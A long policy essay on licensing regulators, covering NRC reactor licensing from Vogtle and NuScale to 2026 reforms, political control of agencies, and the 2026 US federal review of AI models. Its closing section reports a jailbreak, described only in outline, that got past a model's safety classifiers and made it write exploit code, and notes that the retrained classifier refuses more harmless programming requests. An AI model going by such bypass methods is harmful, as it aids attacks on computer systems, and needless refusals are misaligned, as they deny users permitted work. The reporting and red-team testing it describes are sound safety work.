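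Most of the delay happened after the NRC had issued the licence. Pielke summarises a Department of Energy review that attributed the delay to engineering that was unfinished when construction began, late deliveries of prefabricated sections, and a workforce that had not built a reactor for 30 years. For some components, between 40% and 80% failed their tests and needed more work. Eash-Gates and colleagues found that workers at Vogtle and the South Carolina site installed concrete eight to 13 times more slowly than the industry's planning guidelines assumed.

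Regulation still added to the cost. In 2009, seven years after Westinghouse had applied for approval of the AP1000, the NRC required the reactor to withstand an aircraft impact, and the company had to redesign the outer building. The combined licence also created a new difficulty, because the NRC had approved the design in such detail that builders needed further approval to depart from it, even when they discovered that two pipes would not fit in the same space. Such changes were common because Westinghouse had packed the equipment so tightly that some of it was almost impossible to install.

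The combined licence reduced the risk that a finished reactor would stand idle, but it worked well only if the design was ready to build. China built four AP1000s under its own regulator and also finished them several years late, which suggests that much of the trouble came from the design and from building it for the first time. Vogtle's second new reactor cost less than its first, so costs might have fallen further if more had been built. The owners' experience has not made others eager to build reactors. Tim Echols, a regulator of Georgia's electricity prices, told S&P Global that he would support another reactor only if the federal government covered cost overruns.

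### Safety and the fuel burned instead

No member of the public is known to have died from radiation released by an American commercial reactor. Walker cites a National Cancer Institute survey that found no increased risk of cancer in 107 counties near nuclear facilities, though other studies found clusters of cases around particular plants.

The worldwide safety record is also good. Our World in Data estimates that nuclear power has caused about 0.03 deaths per terawatt-hour, roughly the electricity that 95,000 American homes use in a year. The figure is about 25 for coal and three for gas, mainly because of air pollution. The nuclear estimate includes deaths from the accidents at Chernobyl in 1986 and Fukushima in 2011. Adding the World Health Organization's projection of up to 4,000 eventual deaths from Chernobyl would roughly double the estimate, but it would still be hundreds of times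 lower than coal's.

Licensing deserves some of the credit for the safety of American reactors. The Chernobyl reactor had no containment building like the one that held at Three Mile Island, and American regulators had long required such protection. It is harder to tell how much the many additional rules of the 1970s improved safety, since severe accidents were already rare.

American reactors have also become much more reliable. They produced about 56% of their maximum possible output in 1980, 66% in 1990 and 88% in 2000. Better training and maintenance after Three Mile Island probably helped, and in 1979 the industry set up its own body to inspect plants and share lessons. Lucas Davis and Catherine Wolfram (2012) found that output rose by about 10% when reactors moved from regulated monopolies to companies that sold power in competitive markets. The NRC shifted to risk-informed oversight,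 which concentrates on the faults most likely to cause serious harm, in 2000, too late to explain most of the improvement.

The benefits of strict rules have to be weighed against the pollution from the plants that generate electricity while a reactor is delayed. Lucas Henneman and colleagues (2023) estimated that fine particles from American coal plants killed about 43,000 people aged 65 or over each year from 1999 to 2007, but only 1,600 in 2020, after many plants had closed or installed better filters. That is about 22 deaths per terawatt-hour in the earlier period and two in 2020. A 1,000-megawatt reactor running 90% of the time generates about 7.9 terawatt-hours a year. If coal plants generated all of that electricity instead, a year's delay would cause about 170 deaths at the earlier rate and 16 at the later one.

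Coal sometimes replaces a missing reactor, but not always, because a utility may have cancelled the reactor for lack of demand. The Tennessee Valley Authority shut several reactors in 1985 over safety concerns, and the economist Edson Severnini (2017) found that coal plants made up nearly all the lost output. Air pollution rose near those plants, and babies born there weighed less.

Lang (2017) goes much further, calculating that if nuclear power had kept growing and getting cheaper as it did before the late 1960s, it might now cost a tenth of what it does and could have prevented up to 9.5 million deaths worldwide. His calculation extends a short early trend for nearly 50 years. Part of that trend came from small demonstration plants, and manufacturers sold some of the cheapest early reactors at a loss, so the trend is weak evidence of what later reactors would have cost.

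Even the smaller estimates should affect how strict a regulator is. At the 1999–2007 rate, delaying 25 large reactors by a year and burning coal instead would kill about as many people as the World Health Organization expects Chernobyl to kill in total. A safety rule that caused such a delay could still be worthwhile if it prevented a disaster that was likely enough. But the NRC judges reactor safety by the risk from radiation and does not count the people who die from coal smoke while a reactor waits for its licence.

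## Licensing new reactor designs, 2008 to 2026

All commercial power reactors running in the United States, including Vogtle's, use ordinary water as coolant, and the NRC wrote most of its rules for such plants. Since 2008 companies have asked the NRC to license reactors that are much smaller, or that use liquid sodium or molten salt instead of water. Some of the older rules fit these designs badly.

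### Rules that assume a large water-cooled reactor

A reactor keeps producing heat after it shuts down, at first about 7% of its full output, or more than 200 megawatts for one of Vogtle's new reactors. Large reactors have traditionally relied on pumps to carry the heat away, and pumps need electricity, so the rules require dependable emergency power. A small reactor designed by the Oregon company NuScale produces 160 megawatts of heat at full power and about 11 just after shutdown. It sits in an underground pool that can absorb this heat without pumps, so an emergency generator would add cost but very little safety.

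According to Orrick's *NRC Issues New Licensing Pathway for Advanced Reactors* (2026), the NRC's rules for both two-step and combined licences are largely tailored to large water-cooled plants. Such rules can be too strict in some respects and too lax in others for a reactor cooled by sodium. Sodium stays liquid without high pressure, so a leak would not fill the building with steam, but sodium burns in air and reacts violently with water, and the rules barely cover those dangers.

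A company whose design does not meet a rule can ask for an exemption. It usually has to show that the design achieves the rule's purpose in another way. NuScale asked for 17 exemptions, and NRC's *NuScale Small Modular Reactor Design Certification* (2023) gives the agency's reasons for granting them all. Four of them show how the process works:

| Usual requirement | NuScale's design | Why the NRC accepted it |
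|---|---|---|
| A licensed operator at the controls of each reactor | Six operators for up to 12 reactors | The safety systems leave operators less to do |
| Dependable emergency power | No safety-grade power supply | No safety function needs electricity |
| Regular leak tests of the whole containment | Inspections and tests of individual parts | Inspectors can examine the entire steel vessel, inside and out |
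| Controls that keep the reactor shut down even if one control rod sticks | The reactor might restart at less than 10% of full power | The cooling system could remove that much heat |

Each exemption takes time to prepare and review, and the company cannot be sure of getting it. The maker of a conventional reactor avoids most of this work, which gives incumbents an advantage, although there is no sign that anyone wrote the rules for that purpose.

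### NuScale's fifteen years with the NRC

NuScale's design came out of research at Oregon State University. The company began talking to the NRC in 2008, and in 2012 it sent the agency an analysis of where the design departed from existing rules. On December 31, 2016, it applied for certification of a 50-megawatt reactor, with up to 12 in each plant. Certification settles most questions about a design in advance, so each customer does not have to defend it again.

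NuScale's application ran to more than 12,000 pages, plus 14 separate technical reports, according to Electricity Forum's *US NRC issues final safety evaluation for NuScale SMR*. The company also gave the agency access to about two million pages of documents. *Lessons-Learned from the Design Certification Review*, a letter by the company's head of regulatory affairs (Bergman, 2021), put the cost of preparing the application and getting it through review at more than half a billion dollars.

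Most of that money paid for engineering, testing and paperwork, and NuScale would have needed much of the engineering anyway to sell a reactor. The rest went to the NRC, whose review took about 250,000 hours, or about $70 million at its rate of roughly $270 an hour.

The NRC finished its safety review of NuScale's design in August 2020, within the 42 months it had planned. But a design certification is legally a regulation, so the agency had to publish a proposed rule and consider public comments. It also had to deal with an employee's formal objection to how NuScale had calculated the building's strength in an earthquake. The certification took effect in February 2023, six years after the application and two and a half years after the safety review.

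By then NuScale had turned to a 77-megawatt version, which would produce more electricity from each reactor. It had applied for approval at the end of 2022, and the NRC granted it in May 2025, two months ahead of schedule.

NuScale's first customer, a group of towns and utilities based in Utah, had planned to build six of the larger reactors in Idaho, and 27 of its 48 members had signed up. Utility Dive reported an early price estimate of $58 per megawatt-hour. In January 2023 the estimate rose to $89, even with federal subsidies. That month David Schlissel, an analyst who had studied the project, told Fortune (2023) that he expected costs to keep rising. The group and NuScale cancelled the project in November.

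Steel had become more expensive, interest rates had risen, and too few towns wanted the electricity at the new price. Faster licensing might have let the project start before some of those increases, but it would not have made the reactors cheap. As with Bombardier's C Series, regulatory approval did not guarantee commercial success.

### What the long review found

NuScale caused some of the extra work itself. According to the NRC's *Lessons Learned from the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission Staff's Review* (2022), the company applied before it had finished its piping design or tested an important new valve. It changed the valves during the review. It also asked for 60 days to answer each of the agency's questions, twice what the staff had proposed, and met that target about 70% of the time.

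The NRC staff criticised themselves too. They had divided the application among specialists who did not always know how much each part mattered to overall safety, so some minor risks got too much attention. Bergman complained that NuScale had to analyse accidents expected far less than once in a million years of operation, including some that would not damage the reactor core. If the company disagreed with the staff, it had no established way to appeal.

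NuScale took one dispute with the NRC's staff directly to the commissioners. The staff wanted to assume that the new valve might fail to close, following a traditional principle that a reactor must survive any single fault. The FAA applies a similar principle to airliners. In July 2019 the commissioners told the staff to drop the assumption for this valve because doing so was consistent with the NRC's overall goals for accident risk.

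The review also found safety problems. In March 2020 the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, a panel of outside experts, raised a concern that the emergency cooling might restart the chain reaction. The reactor's water contains boron, which restrains the reaction by absorbing neutrons. When the water boils, the steam leaves the boron behind, so the water that condenses and flows back into the core contains little of it. For the larger version, NuScale added holes inside the reactor to mix the water and a system to supply extra boron, according to the NRC.

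NRC staff found another weakness in the steam generators. NuScale first stated that its design would prevent unstable flow in their tubes, but later claimed only to reduce it. The company had not tested the effects of reversed flow, which could damage the tubes and interfere with emergency cooling. The NRC certified the design anyway, but the first applicant seeking to use it would have to settle this question and two others.

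Nobody has built the reactor, so it is impossible to say whether these discoveries prevented an accident. They do show that some of the expensive review was useful, and that the outside experts could notice an issue the company and the staff had not resolved.

### Oklo's rejected application

Oklo, a California start-up, had much shorter dealings with the agency. In March 2020 it applied for a combined licence to build and run Aurora, a 1.5-megawatt reactor, at the Idaho National Laboratory. The NRC found gaps in the application but accepted it for a special two-step review. The staff expected to settle four basic matters in the first five months and then plan the full review.

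Two of the four remained open. Oklo had not adequately explained how it identified the worst plausible accident, or why none of the equipment for controlling the reaction, removing heat and containing radioactive material had to meet the strictest safety standards. The NRC asked for details in meetings and written questions. In December 2020 Oklo asked for a pause, and in July 2021 it submitted two reports on its methods. The NRC staff judged them too general and said the revised versions added nothing substantial. The agency rejected the application in January 2022.

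Oklo seems to have been mainly at fault. A very small reactor might well need less safety equipment, but a regulator cannot confirm that without seeing the calculations. The NRC's rejection letter, *Oklo Inc* (2022), adds that Oklo had tried an industry method for choosing which accidents to analyse, one the NRC later endorsed, but then used its own. The letter gives only the agency's side, though it cites a long series of dated requests and replies.

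The NRC also made a mistake by accepting an application it knew was incomplete. Returning it at once could have saved both sides more than a year. The staff made no finding about whether Aurora was safe, so the case is poor evidence that the NRC rejects good reactors. Oklo was free to apply again. It has since made its design much larger, and in 2025 the Energy Department selected it for a programme that does not require an NRC licence.

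### Weighing how often against how bad

Many reformers want the NRC to rely more on risk-informed regulation, in which the requirements depend on how likely an accident is and how much harm it would do. The following invented example compares a large reactor that needs emergency power with a small one that does not:

| | Large reactor, 1,000 MW | Small reactor, 50 MW |
|---|---|---|
| Outside power fails | Once in 20 years | Once in 20 years |
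| Chance that cooling then fails | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
| Frequency of the accident | Once in 200,000 years | Once in 2 million years |
| People seriously harmed | 1,000 | 50 |
| Average number harmed per year | 0.005 | 0.000025 |

The last row is the frequency multiplied by the harm. Replacing the large reactor would take 20 small ones, which together would harm an average of 0.0005 people a year, a tenth as many. A rule requiring emergency generators at each small reactor would therefore be hard to justify.

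The conclusion depends on the estimate that the small reactor's cooling fails only once in 100,000 attempts. If the true figure is one in 1,000, the 20 small reactors are ten times as dangerous as the large one. Nobody has years of operating records for a new design, so the estimate must come from calculations and tests. An overlooked problem, such as the one with boron in NuScale's design, could make the estimate badly wrong, as Boeing's mistaken assumption about pilots did to the estimate for MCAS.

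The method that Oklo abandoned uses the same two quantities. For an event expected once in 100 years, the target is to keep the radiation dose at the edge of the site below about 10 millisieverts, roughly the dose from a CT scan of the abdomen. For an event expected once in 10,000 years, the target is 250 millisieverts.

### The reforms from 2019 to 2026

The Nuclear Energy Innovation and Modernization Act of January 2019 required the NRC to set schedules for its reviews and look for ways to approve designs in stages. It also gave the agency until the end of 2027 to write licensing rules that would suit any reactor technology.

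Congress went further in the ADVANCE Act of July 2024, which made four main changes:

- **Mission.** The NRC had to rewrite its mission statement so that its regulation would be efficient and would not unnecessarily limit the use of nuclear energy or its benefits. It adopted a new statement in January 2025.
- **Fees.** Developers of advanced reactors now pay less than half the usual hourly rate for reviews.
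- **Deadlines.** If a company wants to build an already approved design next to an existing reactor, the staff should finish their review in 18 months and the commissioners should decide within 25.
- **Prizes.** The Energy Department may refund the NRC fees of the first companies cleared to operate advanced reactors in several categories. A construction permit is not enough.

President Trump's Executive Order 14300, signed on 23 May 2025, set an 18-month limit for decisions on any new reactor and a one-year limit for decisions on keeping an existing reactor running. It called for enforcing these limits by capping the fees the NRC can collect. The order also directed the agency to weigh the economic and security benefits of nuclear power alongside safety, and to rewrite its regulations completely by November 2026.

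Part 53, the set of rules that Congress requested in 2019, took effect on 29 April 2026. It sets safety goals and gives designers more freedom in how to meet them, instead of assuming that a reactor has the equipment of a water-cooled plant. K&L Gates' *Navigating Nuclear* (2026) stresses that Part 53 is voluntary, so a company can still apply under the older rules.

A second order in May 2025 expanded a separate route through the Department of Energy, which can authorise test reactors without an NRC licence. The order's goal was for three reactors to reach criticality, a self-sustaining chain reaction, by 4 July 2026. Reactors built by Antares, Valar Atomics and Deployable Energy did so in June, according to the Department of Energy (2026), and Aalo Atomics followed in early July. Deployable and Aalo ran their tests at zero power, meaning the reactors produced almost no heat. Such a test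 can confirm calculations about the chain reaction but cannot show that the cooling system works.

Newsroom America's *NRC Finalizes Rule to Streamline Licensing* (2026) reports that commercial applicants to the NRC may now use evidence from reactors authorised by the Energy Department or the Department of War. They must still meet the NRC's requirements and explain how their reactor differs from the one tested.

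The reforms had reached different stages by the end of November 2026:

| Reform | Status |
|---|---|
| Part 53 | In force since April 2026 |
| Use of government test data | Final rule announced in October 2026 |
| Faster hearings when opponents challenge a licence | Final rule announced in October 2026 |
| Narrower reviews by the outside experts | Final rule announced in November 2026 |
| Separate rules for very small reactors | Proposed in May 2026 |
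| Wider rewriting of reactor rules | Proposals published in July and September 2026 |

Patel (2026) reports in *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul* that the July proposal alone runs to 553 pages. In October, a month before the president's deadline, the NRC described the rule on government test data as the first major change to its reactor regulations completed under the order, so it had finished little of the rewriting by then.

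### How long recent reviews took

The recent record is better than the NRC's reputation suggests. The table counts the months from the agency's acceptance of an application to the final approval:

| Project | Type of approval | Accepted | Approved | Months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NuScale, 50 MW | Design certification | March 2017 | February 2023 | 71 |
| Kairos Hermes | Permit to build a test reactor | November 2021 | December 2023 | 24 |
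| NuScale, 77 MW | Standard design approval | July 2023 | May 2025 | 22 |
| Kairos Hermes 2 | Permit to build test reactors | September 2023 | November 2024 | 14 |
| TerraPower, Wyoming | Permit to build a power reactor | May 2024 | March 2026 | 22 |

Kairos Power, a California company developing reactors cooled by molten salt, obtained both permits for its Hermes projects before the 2025 order. The second permit took much less time than the first. By then the NRC had already studied the technology and had simplified the hearing that the law requires even when nobody objects to a licence. According to *Advancing Regulatory Efficiency* (Finan 2025), that hearing took about four months for the first Hermes project and ten weeks for the second.

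TerraPower won the first American permit in more than 40 years for a commercial reactor not cooled by water. The NRC originally expected to finish its review in August 2026. After the executive order, it shortened the schedule by having managers, lawyers and outside experts examine the application at the same time instead of in turn. The staff completed their safety evaluation on 1 December 2025, and the commissioners approved the permit three months later, but the review still took longer than the 18 months set by the order.

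These times are not directly comparable with NuScale's 71 months. Turning the approval into a regulation took about 30 of those months, and the other projects did not need that step. A construction permit also requires less detail than a design certification, and TerraPower still needs an operating licence. Finan observes that developers of new designs are returning to this older two-step process, which brings back the risk of an expensive delay after the plant is built.

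### Excess caution or weaker review?

The reformers have good evidence that the NRC wasted time. A national laboratory study cited by Finan found that the compulsory hearings typically delayed a licence by about six months and achieved little. Internal legal and management reviews and the outside experts' reviews had together sometimes taken a third of the schedule. Running them in parallel saves time without removing any. The NRC's own account of the NuScale review also supports the complaint that its staff spent too much effort on small risks. Delay also harms safety if coal or gas plants run in a reactor's place.

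The same evidence weakens the argument for firm deadlines, because the NRC issued Kairos's second permit in only 14 months without one. Deadlines could also compromise safety. Drugs that the FDA approved just before its deadlines have had safety problems, and an NRC that loses fee income when a review runs late would face similar pressure to finish on time. It could meet the deadline by refusing a licence, but a president who wants more reactors is unlikely to welcome that, and he has gained more control over the commissioners.

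Critics worry more about who will check the reactors. Under the November 2026 rule, the outside experts concentrate on safety-significant matters, including "truly novel or noteworthy" technology, according to Newsroom America's *NRC Streamlines Advisory Committee Role to Speed Advanced Nuclear Licensing* (2026). This makes them less likely to find an unexpected problem in a part of the design that everyone considered routine. The committee's chairman supports the change. Repeating a full review for the tenth copy of a reactor would waste the experts' time, and NuScale's unusual cooling system would presumably still qualify for their attention.

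The use of Energy Department tests revives the Atomic Energy Commission's old conflict between promoting nuclear power and ensuring its safety. The Energy Department promotes nuclear power today, and its leaders had publicly committed to the July 2026 goal. The president ordered the NRC not to revisit risks that the department had already addressed. The final rule is more careful, since it leaves the burden of proof on the applicant. How much independent checking remains will depend on how closely NRC staff examine the department's evidence, especially when a reactor has undergone only a zero-power test.

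Some of the new designs also do without older protections. EFI Foundation's *Making SMR Projects Blue Chip Investments* (2024), which is sympathetic to small reactors, notes that several developers hope to eliminate the concrete containment dome, reduce the number of operators or build closer to towns. Edwin Lyman of the Union of Concerned Scientists, a frequent critic of the industry, objects that TerraPower's reactor will have no conventional containment building. The reactor relies on several other barriers to hold radioactive material, and its low-pressure sodium coolant makes a steam-tight dome less necessary. But the containment at Three Mile Island worked even though the operators and much of the other equipment failed. A designer who removes such a backup needs strong evidence that the remaining barriers will not fail together.

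The changes to the order and length of reviews look well justified, but the case for narrowing their scope is weaker. A few years without a serious accident would not show whether narrower reviews are safe enough. If a design averaged one severe accident per 10,000 years of reactor operation, 20 reactors would have about a 98% chance of running for a decade without one.

### Writing rules before the technology settles

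The NRC spent seven years writing Part 53. In 2023 its staff produced a draft of about 1,200 pages containing two alternative sets of rules, and a year later the commissioners told them to drop one. The NRC issued TerraPower's construction permit three weeks before the final version was ready, under licensing rules that date from the 1950s. According to the Breakthrough Institute's *The NRC Issues Construction Permit for Terrapower’s Natrium Reactor*, TerraPower's application was the first for a power reactor to be based fully on risk-informed methods. A regulator can therefore license an unfamiliar technology before writing a complete rulebook for it, if the regulator has the power to grant exemptions and enough experts to judge them.

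Waiting also lets the regulator learn from real applications. A detailed rulebook for small reactors written in 2010 could not have drawn on the boron problem that reviewers of the NuScale design found ten years later. It might also have tied its requirements to a 50-megawatt reactor that NuScale had stopped trying to sell by 2023.

The disadvantage falls mainly on the first applicants, who must pay to resolve questions that later companies can treat as settled. NuScale could afford this partly because the federal government shared the cost. The ADVANCE Act's prizes would repay some of the cost to future first applicants, but only if their reactors begin operating.

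## Political control of regulators and the 2026 federal review of AI models

Three weeks after President Trump ordered the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to license reactors faster, he dismissed one of its five commissioners. An official who can refuse a licence can use that power to reward supporters or punish critics, and elections held every four years are slow to correct such abuse. Whether licensing is compatible with liberal democracy therefore depends largely on the legal limits on the licensing agency.

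### What restrains a licensing agency

Congress specifies by statute what an agency may consider. The FDA may refuse a drug because the evidence does not show that it is safe and effective, but not because of which political candidate the company's chief executive supported. The agency publishes its standards, usually after inviting comments on a draft, so companies know in advance what they must prove. When it refuses an application, it must give the company its reasons and keep a record of the supporting evidence.

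A company can challenge an agency's decision in court. Under the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946, judges can overturn a decision they find "arbitrary" or "capricious", for instance because the agency's reasons contradict its own evidence. Congressional committees can question officials and demand documents, and Congress can cut the agency's budget or change its powers. At some agencies, including the NRC, commissioners also have fixed terms by law and the president can dismiss them only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office", a protection the FDA's commissioner has never had.

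Most of these checks work only together. Judges cannot tell whether a refusal was arbitrary if the agency gave no reasons, and a company cannot show that officials departed from an unpublished standard.

### Twelve years to sell a pill without a prescription

In 1999 the FDA approved Plan B, an emergency contraceptive taken soon after sex, as a prescription drug. In February 2001 a group of health organisations petitioned the agency to let pharmacies sell it without a prescription. Under President George W. Bush, the FDA delayed for years and then allowed such sales only to adults. In 2009 Edward Korman, a federal judge in New York, found that political pressure had influenced the agency and ordered it to reconsider.

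By 2011 the agency's scientists and its commissioner had concluded that a one-pill version was safe to sell to anyone. On 7 December that year, Kathleen Sebelius, President Obama's health secretary, overruled them. According to *Tummino v. Hamburg*, the Center for Reproductive Rights' account from the plaintiffs' side, she said the manufacturer's data had not convinced her to allow sales to all ages. Girls of 16 and under still needed a prescription, and pharmacists had to keep the pills behind the counter.

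Korman struck down these restrictions on 5 April 2013. FDA Law Blog's *Federal Court Orders FDA to Approve OTC Emergency Contraception Without Restrictions* (2013) reports that he called the secretary's intervention "politically motivated" and "unprecedented". The government appealed but then dropped the appeal, and the FDA approved unrestricted sale of the one-pill version that June.

The court could act because the statute confined the decision to scientific questions and the FDA had put its own answer in writing, so Korman could compare the secretary's reasons with the record. But the remedy came in 2013, 18 months after the secretary's decision and more than 12 years after the first petition. That was too late for anyone who had needed the drug in 2011, since it becomes less effective the longer a woman waits to take it, as Korman noted in a later order in *Tummino v. Hamburg*.

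Campaigners and individual women sued, but the manufacturer did not. A drug company has reason to avoid a public fight with the FDA because it will need the agency's approval for its next product. Wardell and Lasagna had complained decades earlier that officials could exploit this dependence.

### Who can dismiss the regulators

Trump dismissed Commissioner Christopher Hanson in June 2025. Trump had first appointed him in 2020, President Biden had made him chairman, and his term ran until 2029. Hanson said the president had not given a cause for the dismissal, although the law required one. A White House spokeswoman replied that organisations work better when their leaders row in the same direction.

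A year later the U.S. Supreme Court's *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026) removed most doubt about whether a president may do this. Trump had dismissed Rebecca Slaughter from the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces competition and consumer law, because her service did not fit his priorities. On 29 June 2026 the Court ruled 6–3 that Congress could not protect her from dismissal. It overruled *Humphrey's Executor*, the 1935 precedent that independent commissions had relied on. Chief Justice Roberts reasoned that the Constitution gives executive power to one elected person so that voters know whom to blame, and that officials outside the president's control tend to become more subservient to Congress.

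The law that protected Slaughter used the same words as the one that protects NRC commissioners. The Court left room for exceptions. It reached a different result about the Federal Reserve on the same day, according to the National Constitution Center's *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director*. But an agency that writes binding rules and issues licences plainly exercises executive power, so neither the NRC nor a new AI agency with similar powers is likely to be an exception.

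The loss of removal protection is easy to exaggerate. The FDA has regulated medicines for more than a century under commissioners whom the president could dismiss, and in the Plan B case a court corrected the decision even though the commissioner had no job security. But a court reviews only the reasons an agency gives. A commissioner who fears dismissal may reach the answer the president wants and justify it well enough that a judge would find nothing to overturn, a risk that removal protection guarded against.

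### The order of 2 June 2026

While the *Slaughter* case was before the Court, the administration was deciding how to handle AI models that can find and exploit software flaws. Trump planned to sign an order on 21 May but postponed it over concerns about American competitiveness, according to Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*. The version he signed on 2 June, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, cut the government's early access to new models from 90 days to 30.

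The order gave agencies 60 days to set up a review. The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects secret government networks, would use a classified test to decide which models have hacking abilities dangerous enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers could choose to give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing a covered model to "other trusted partners", and could work with officials to select those partners. The 30 days therefore run until the first limited release, not until the public can use the model.

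The law firm Ropes & Gray points out that classified criteria do not go through the usual public comment, and that a developer may not know in advance whether its model qualifies. Another firm, Davis Wright Tremaine, raised the possibility of officials using the review to extract concessions.

The order provides that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises a licensing requirement. A White House official later told Axios that the order bars mandatory licensing, but it does not forbid officials to impose it under other laws, and a separate clause preserves every agency's existing legal powers. Ten days after the signing, the Commerce Department used one of those powers.

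### Eighteen days without Fable

On 9 June Anthropic released two versions of the same model. Mythos 5, which could find and exploit software flaws better than almost any human expert, went to a small group of organisations for defensive work. Fable 5 went to the public with strong safeguards, including smaller AI systems called classifiers that watch for and block dangerous requests. Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, then found a way of wording requests, known as a jailbreak, that got past some of those safeguards.

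| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 11 June | Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, tells Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent about the jailbreak |
| 12 June | Commerce restricts foreign access, and Anthropic withdraws both models |
| 26 June | Commerce lets some American organisations use Mythos 5 again |
| 30 June | Commerce withdraws the restrictions |
| 1 July | Fable 5 returns to the public |

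*The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reconstructs the events of 12 June from interviews with people on several sides. Officials gave Anthropic 90 minutes to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the models. Shortly after five that afternoon, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent a letter requiring a licence before any foreign national, in the United States or abroad, could use either model. The requirement covered Anthropic's foreign employees. The company could not reliably check its users' nationality, so by ten that night it had switched both models off for everyone.

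Trump personally authorised the restriction, according to Quartz (2026).

### Two accounts of the same jailbreak

The government never published its evidence, so its case comes from officials and advisers. David Sacks, an adviser to Trump and formerly his AI czar, wrote that a trusted partner had shown how to remove Fable's safeguards and that Amodei had refused to fix the problem. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) quotes him describing the result as the "operability of a cyber weapon". An official told Politico that the controls were "a last resort after begging them for hours", according to IAPP's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic*. Officials told FOX Business, in *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, that Amazon and five other companies had unlocked the model's full hacking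 abilities. They also said they had told Anthropic that the release would be the first test of the new order.

Officials were also concerned about who already had Mythos. Albergotti (2026) reports in *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* that they suspected a China-linked group had used it. Anthropic had given the government a list of 111 organisations that would get an earlier version, then added about 50 more. One was a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of ties to China, and Anthropic cut off its access at their request. According to Herrera and Nolan, the NSA was pressing for emergency export controls even before Fable's release.

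This is a serious rationale. If a simple trick gave the public a tool that could break into banks, every hour of delay raised the risk of an attack that could not be undone, and a hearing the following month would have come too late. Officials could also switch the model back on later.

Anthropic gives a different account. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that the letter gave no specific details and that officials described the evidence to the company only verbally. It also says that the jailbreak amounted to asking the model to read some code and fix the flaws, and that this turned up a few minor, known vulnerabilities. A source close to the company told FOX Business that Anthropic never refused to fix anything. Anthropic also says that the White House didn't mention Chinese access in their conversations about the jailbreak.

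Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) gave a fuller description after two more weeks of tests. In one case, Amazon's researchers had got Fable to write code that showed how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic gave the same task to eight other models, including its own much weaker Haiku 4.5 and a Chinese model, Kimi K2.7, and all eight could do it. Anthropic still trained a new classifier, which blocks the technique more than 99% of the time but also causes more harmless programming requests to be refused. Anthropic reports that testers at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found both the old and the new safeguards extremely strong.

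Anthropic had a great deal of money at stake when it ran its tests, so it was not a neutral judge. But it published a claim that outsiders could check, and officials did not answer with evidence of their own. On the public record, the jailbreak looks like a weak reason for withdrawing the model. The suspicion about China might have been a better reason, but it concerned Mythos and does not seem to have required removing Fable from ordinary customers.

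### Was using the model an export?

U.S. export law normally covers things that leave the country, such as machine tools or chip designs. It also treats showing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export to that person's home country. For example, an American company that gives secret chip designs to a French engineer in Texas has exported them to France under this rule.

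Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, which privately tells one company that it needs a licence, with immediate effect. Commerce had often sent such letters to makers of chips and chip-making equipment to block sales to China. But Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic Export Controls Directive* calls this letter's breadth unprecedented because it applied to foreign nationals everywhere.

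Bloomberg published the letter on 16 June. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* examines the two provisions that Lutnick cited. The first is a regulation on military-intelligence users in a few countries, including Russia and China. Lutnick did not explain how it could cover a Canadian student. The second lets the government place interim controls on emerging technology that is essential to national security.

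Neither provision settles whether using a model counts as receiving it. A person who types a question into Fable receives an answer but not the model's weights, the billions of numbers that make it work. Commerce has treated cloud computing as a service outside the export rules, and its rule on foreigners inside the country covers source code but not finished software. Rozenshtein notes that the House of Representatives passed a bill in January to extend export controls to remote access, which would have been unnecessary if the law already covered it.

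He still found the government's authority plausible, because some of a model's answers, such as instructions for building a hacking tool, might be controlled technology. That argument could justify blocking those answers, but it would justify blocking every answer only if Anthropic's safeguards could not separate the dangerous ones from the rest, which was in dispute. Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI told Herrera and Nolan that the letter was "on very shaky legal ground".

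No court had ruled on the question before Commerce withdrew the letter. Anthropic complied and negotiated. On 23 June, another company, Legion Legaltech, filed the lawsuit that the Harvard essay describes.

### The delayed release of GPT-5.6

The government asked OpenAI to limit its next release but did not order it to. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reports that the request came from two White House offices, one responsible for cybersecurity and one for science policy, and that they wanted the model limited to partners the government had approved. The preview began on 26 June. Quartz (2026) reports that there were 20 partners, and quotes a memo in which Altman told employees that the government was approving access customer by customer.

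OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) said that such a process should not become the long-term default, because it kept the best tools from people who needed them, including those who defend computer systems. The company had cooperated because it thought this was the surest way to a broad release within weeks. In OpenAI's tests, the model identified flaws in two web browsers and some building blocks of an attack, but could not produce a complete working attack on its own. The government published no finding that contradicted this.

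CAISI tested the model while OpenAI's engineers stayed in Washington to answer questions. OpenAI released it to the public on 9 July, 13 days after the preview began. When Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6* (2026) described this as a green light, a White House official objected that "no such permission is required or granted". Yet a week earlier, Lutnick had written that his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5", according to Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*.

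The official was right that the law did not require OpenAI to wait. But the request came less than two weeks after the government had forced OpenAI's main rival to withdraw its best product, and a sensible company would not have treated it as optional. The 20 approved partners also benefited by getting to use the model before their competitors.

### The comparison with a statutory regime

In most respects the 2026 restrictions had weaker checks than an ordinary refusal by the FDA:

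| Check | FDA refuses a drug | Commerce restricts Fable and Mythos |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose set by statute | Safety and effectiveness | Export control, with a doubtful fit |
| Published standards | Regulations and detailed guidance | None for jailbreaks |
| Reasons and record | Written reasons, based on the company's trials | A letter without specifics, and verbal evidence |
| Appeal to a court | Judges can overturn an arbitrary decision | The statute excludes that kind of review |
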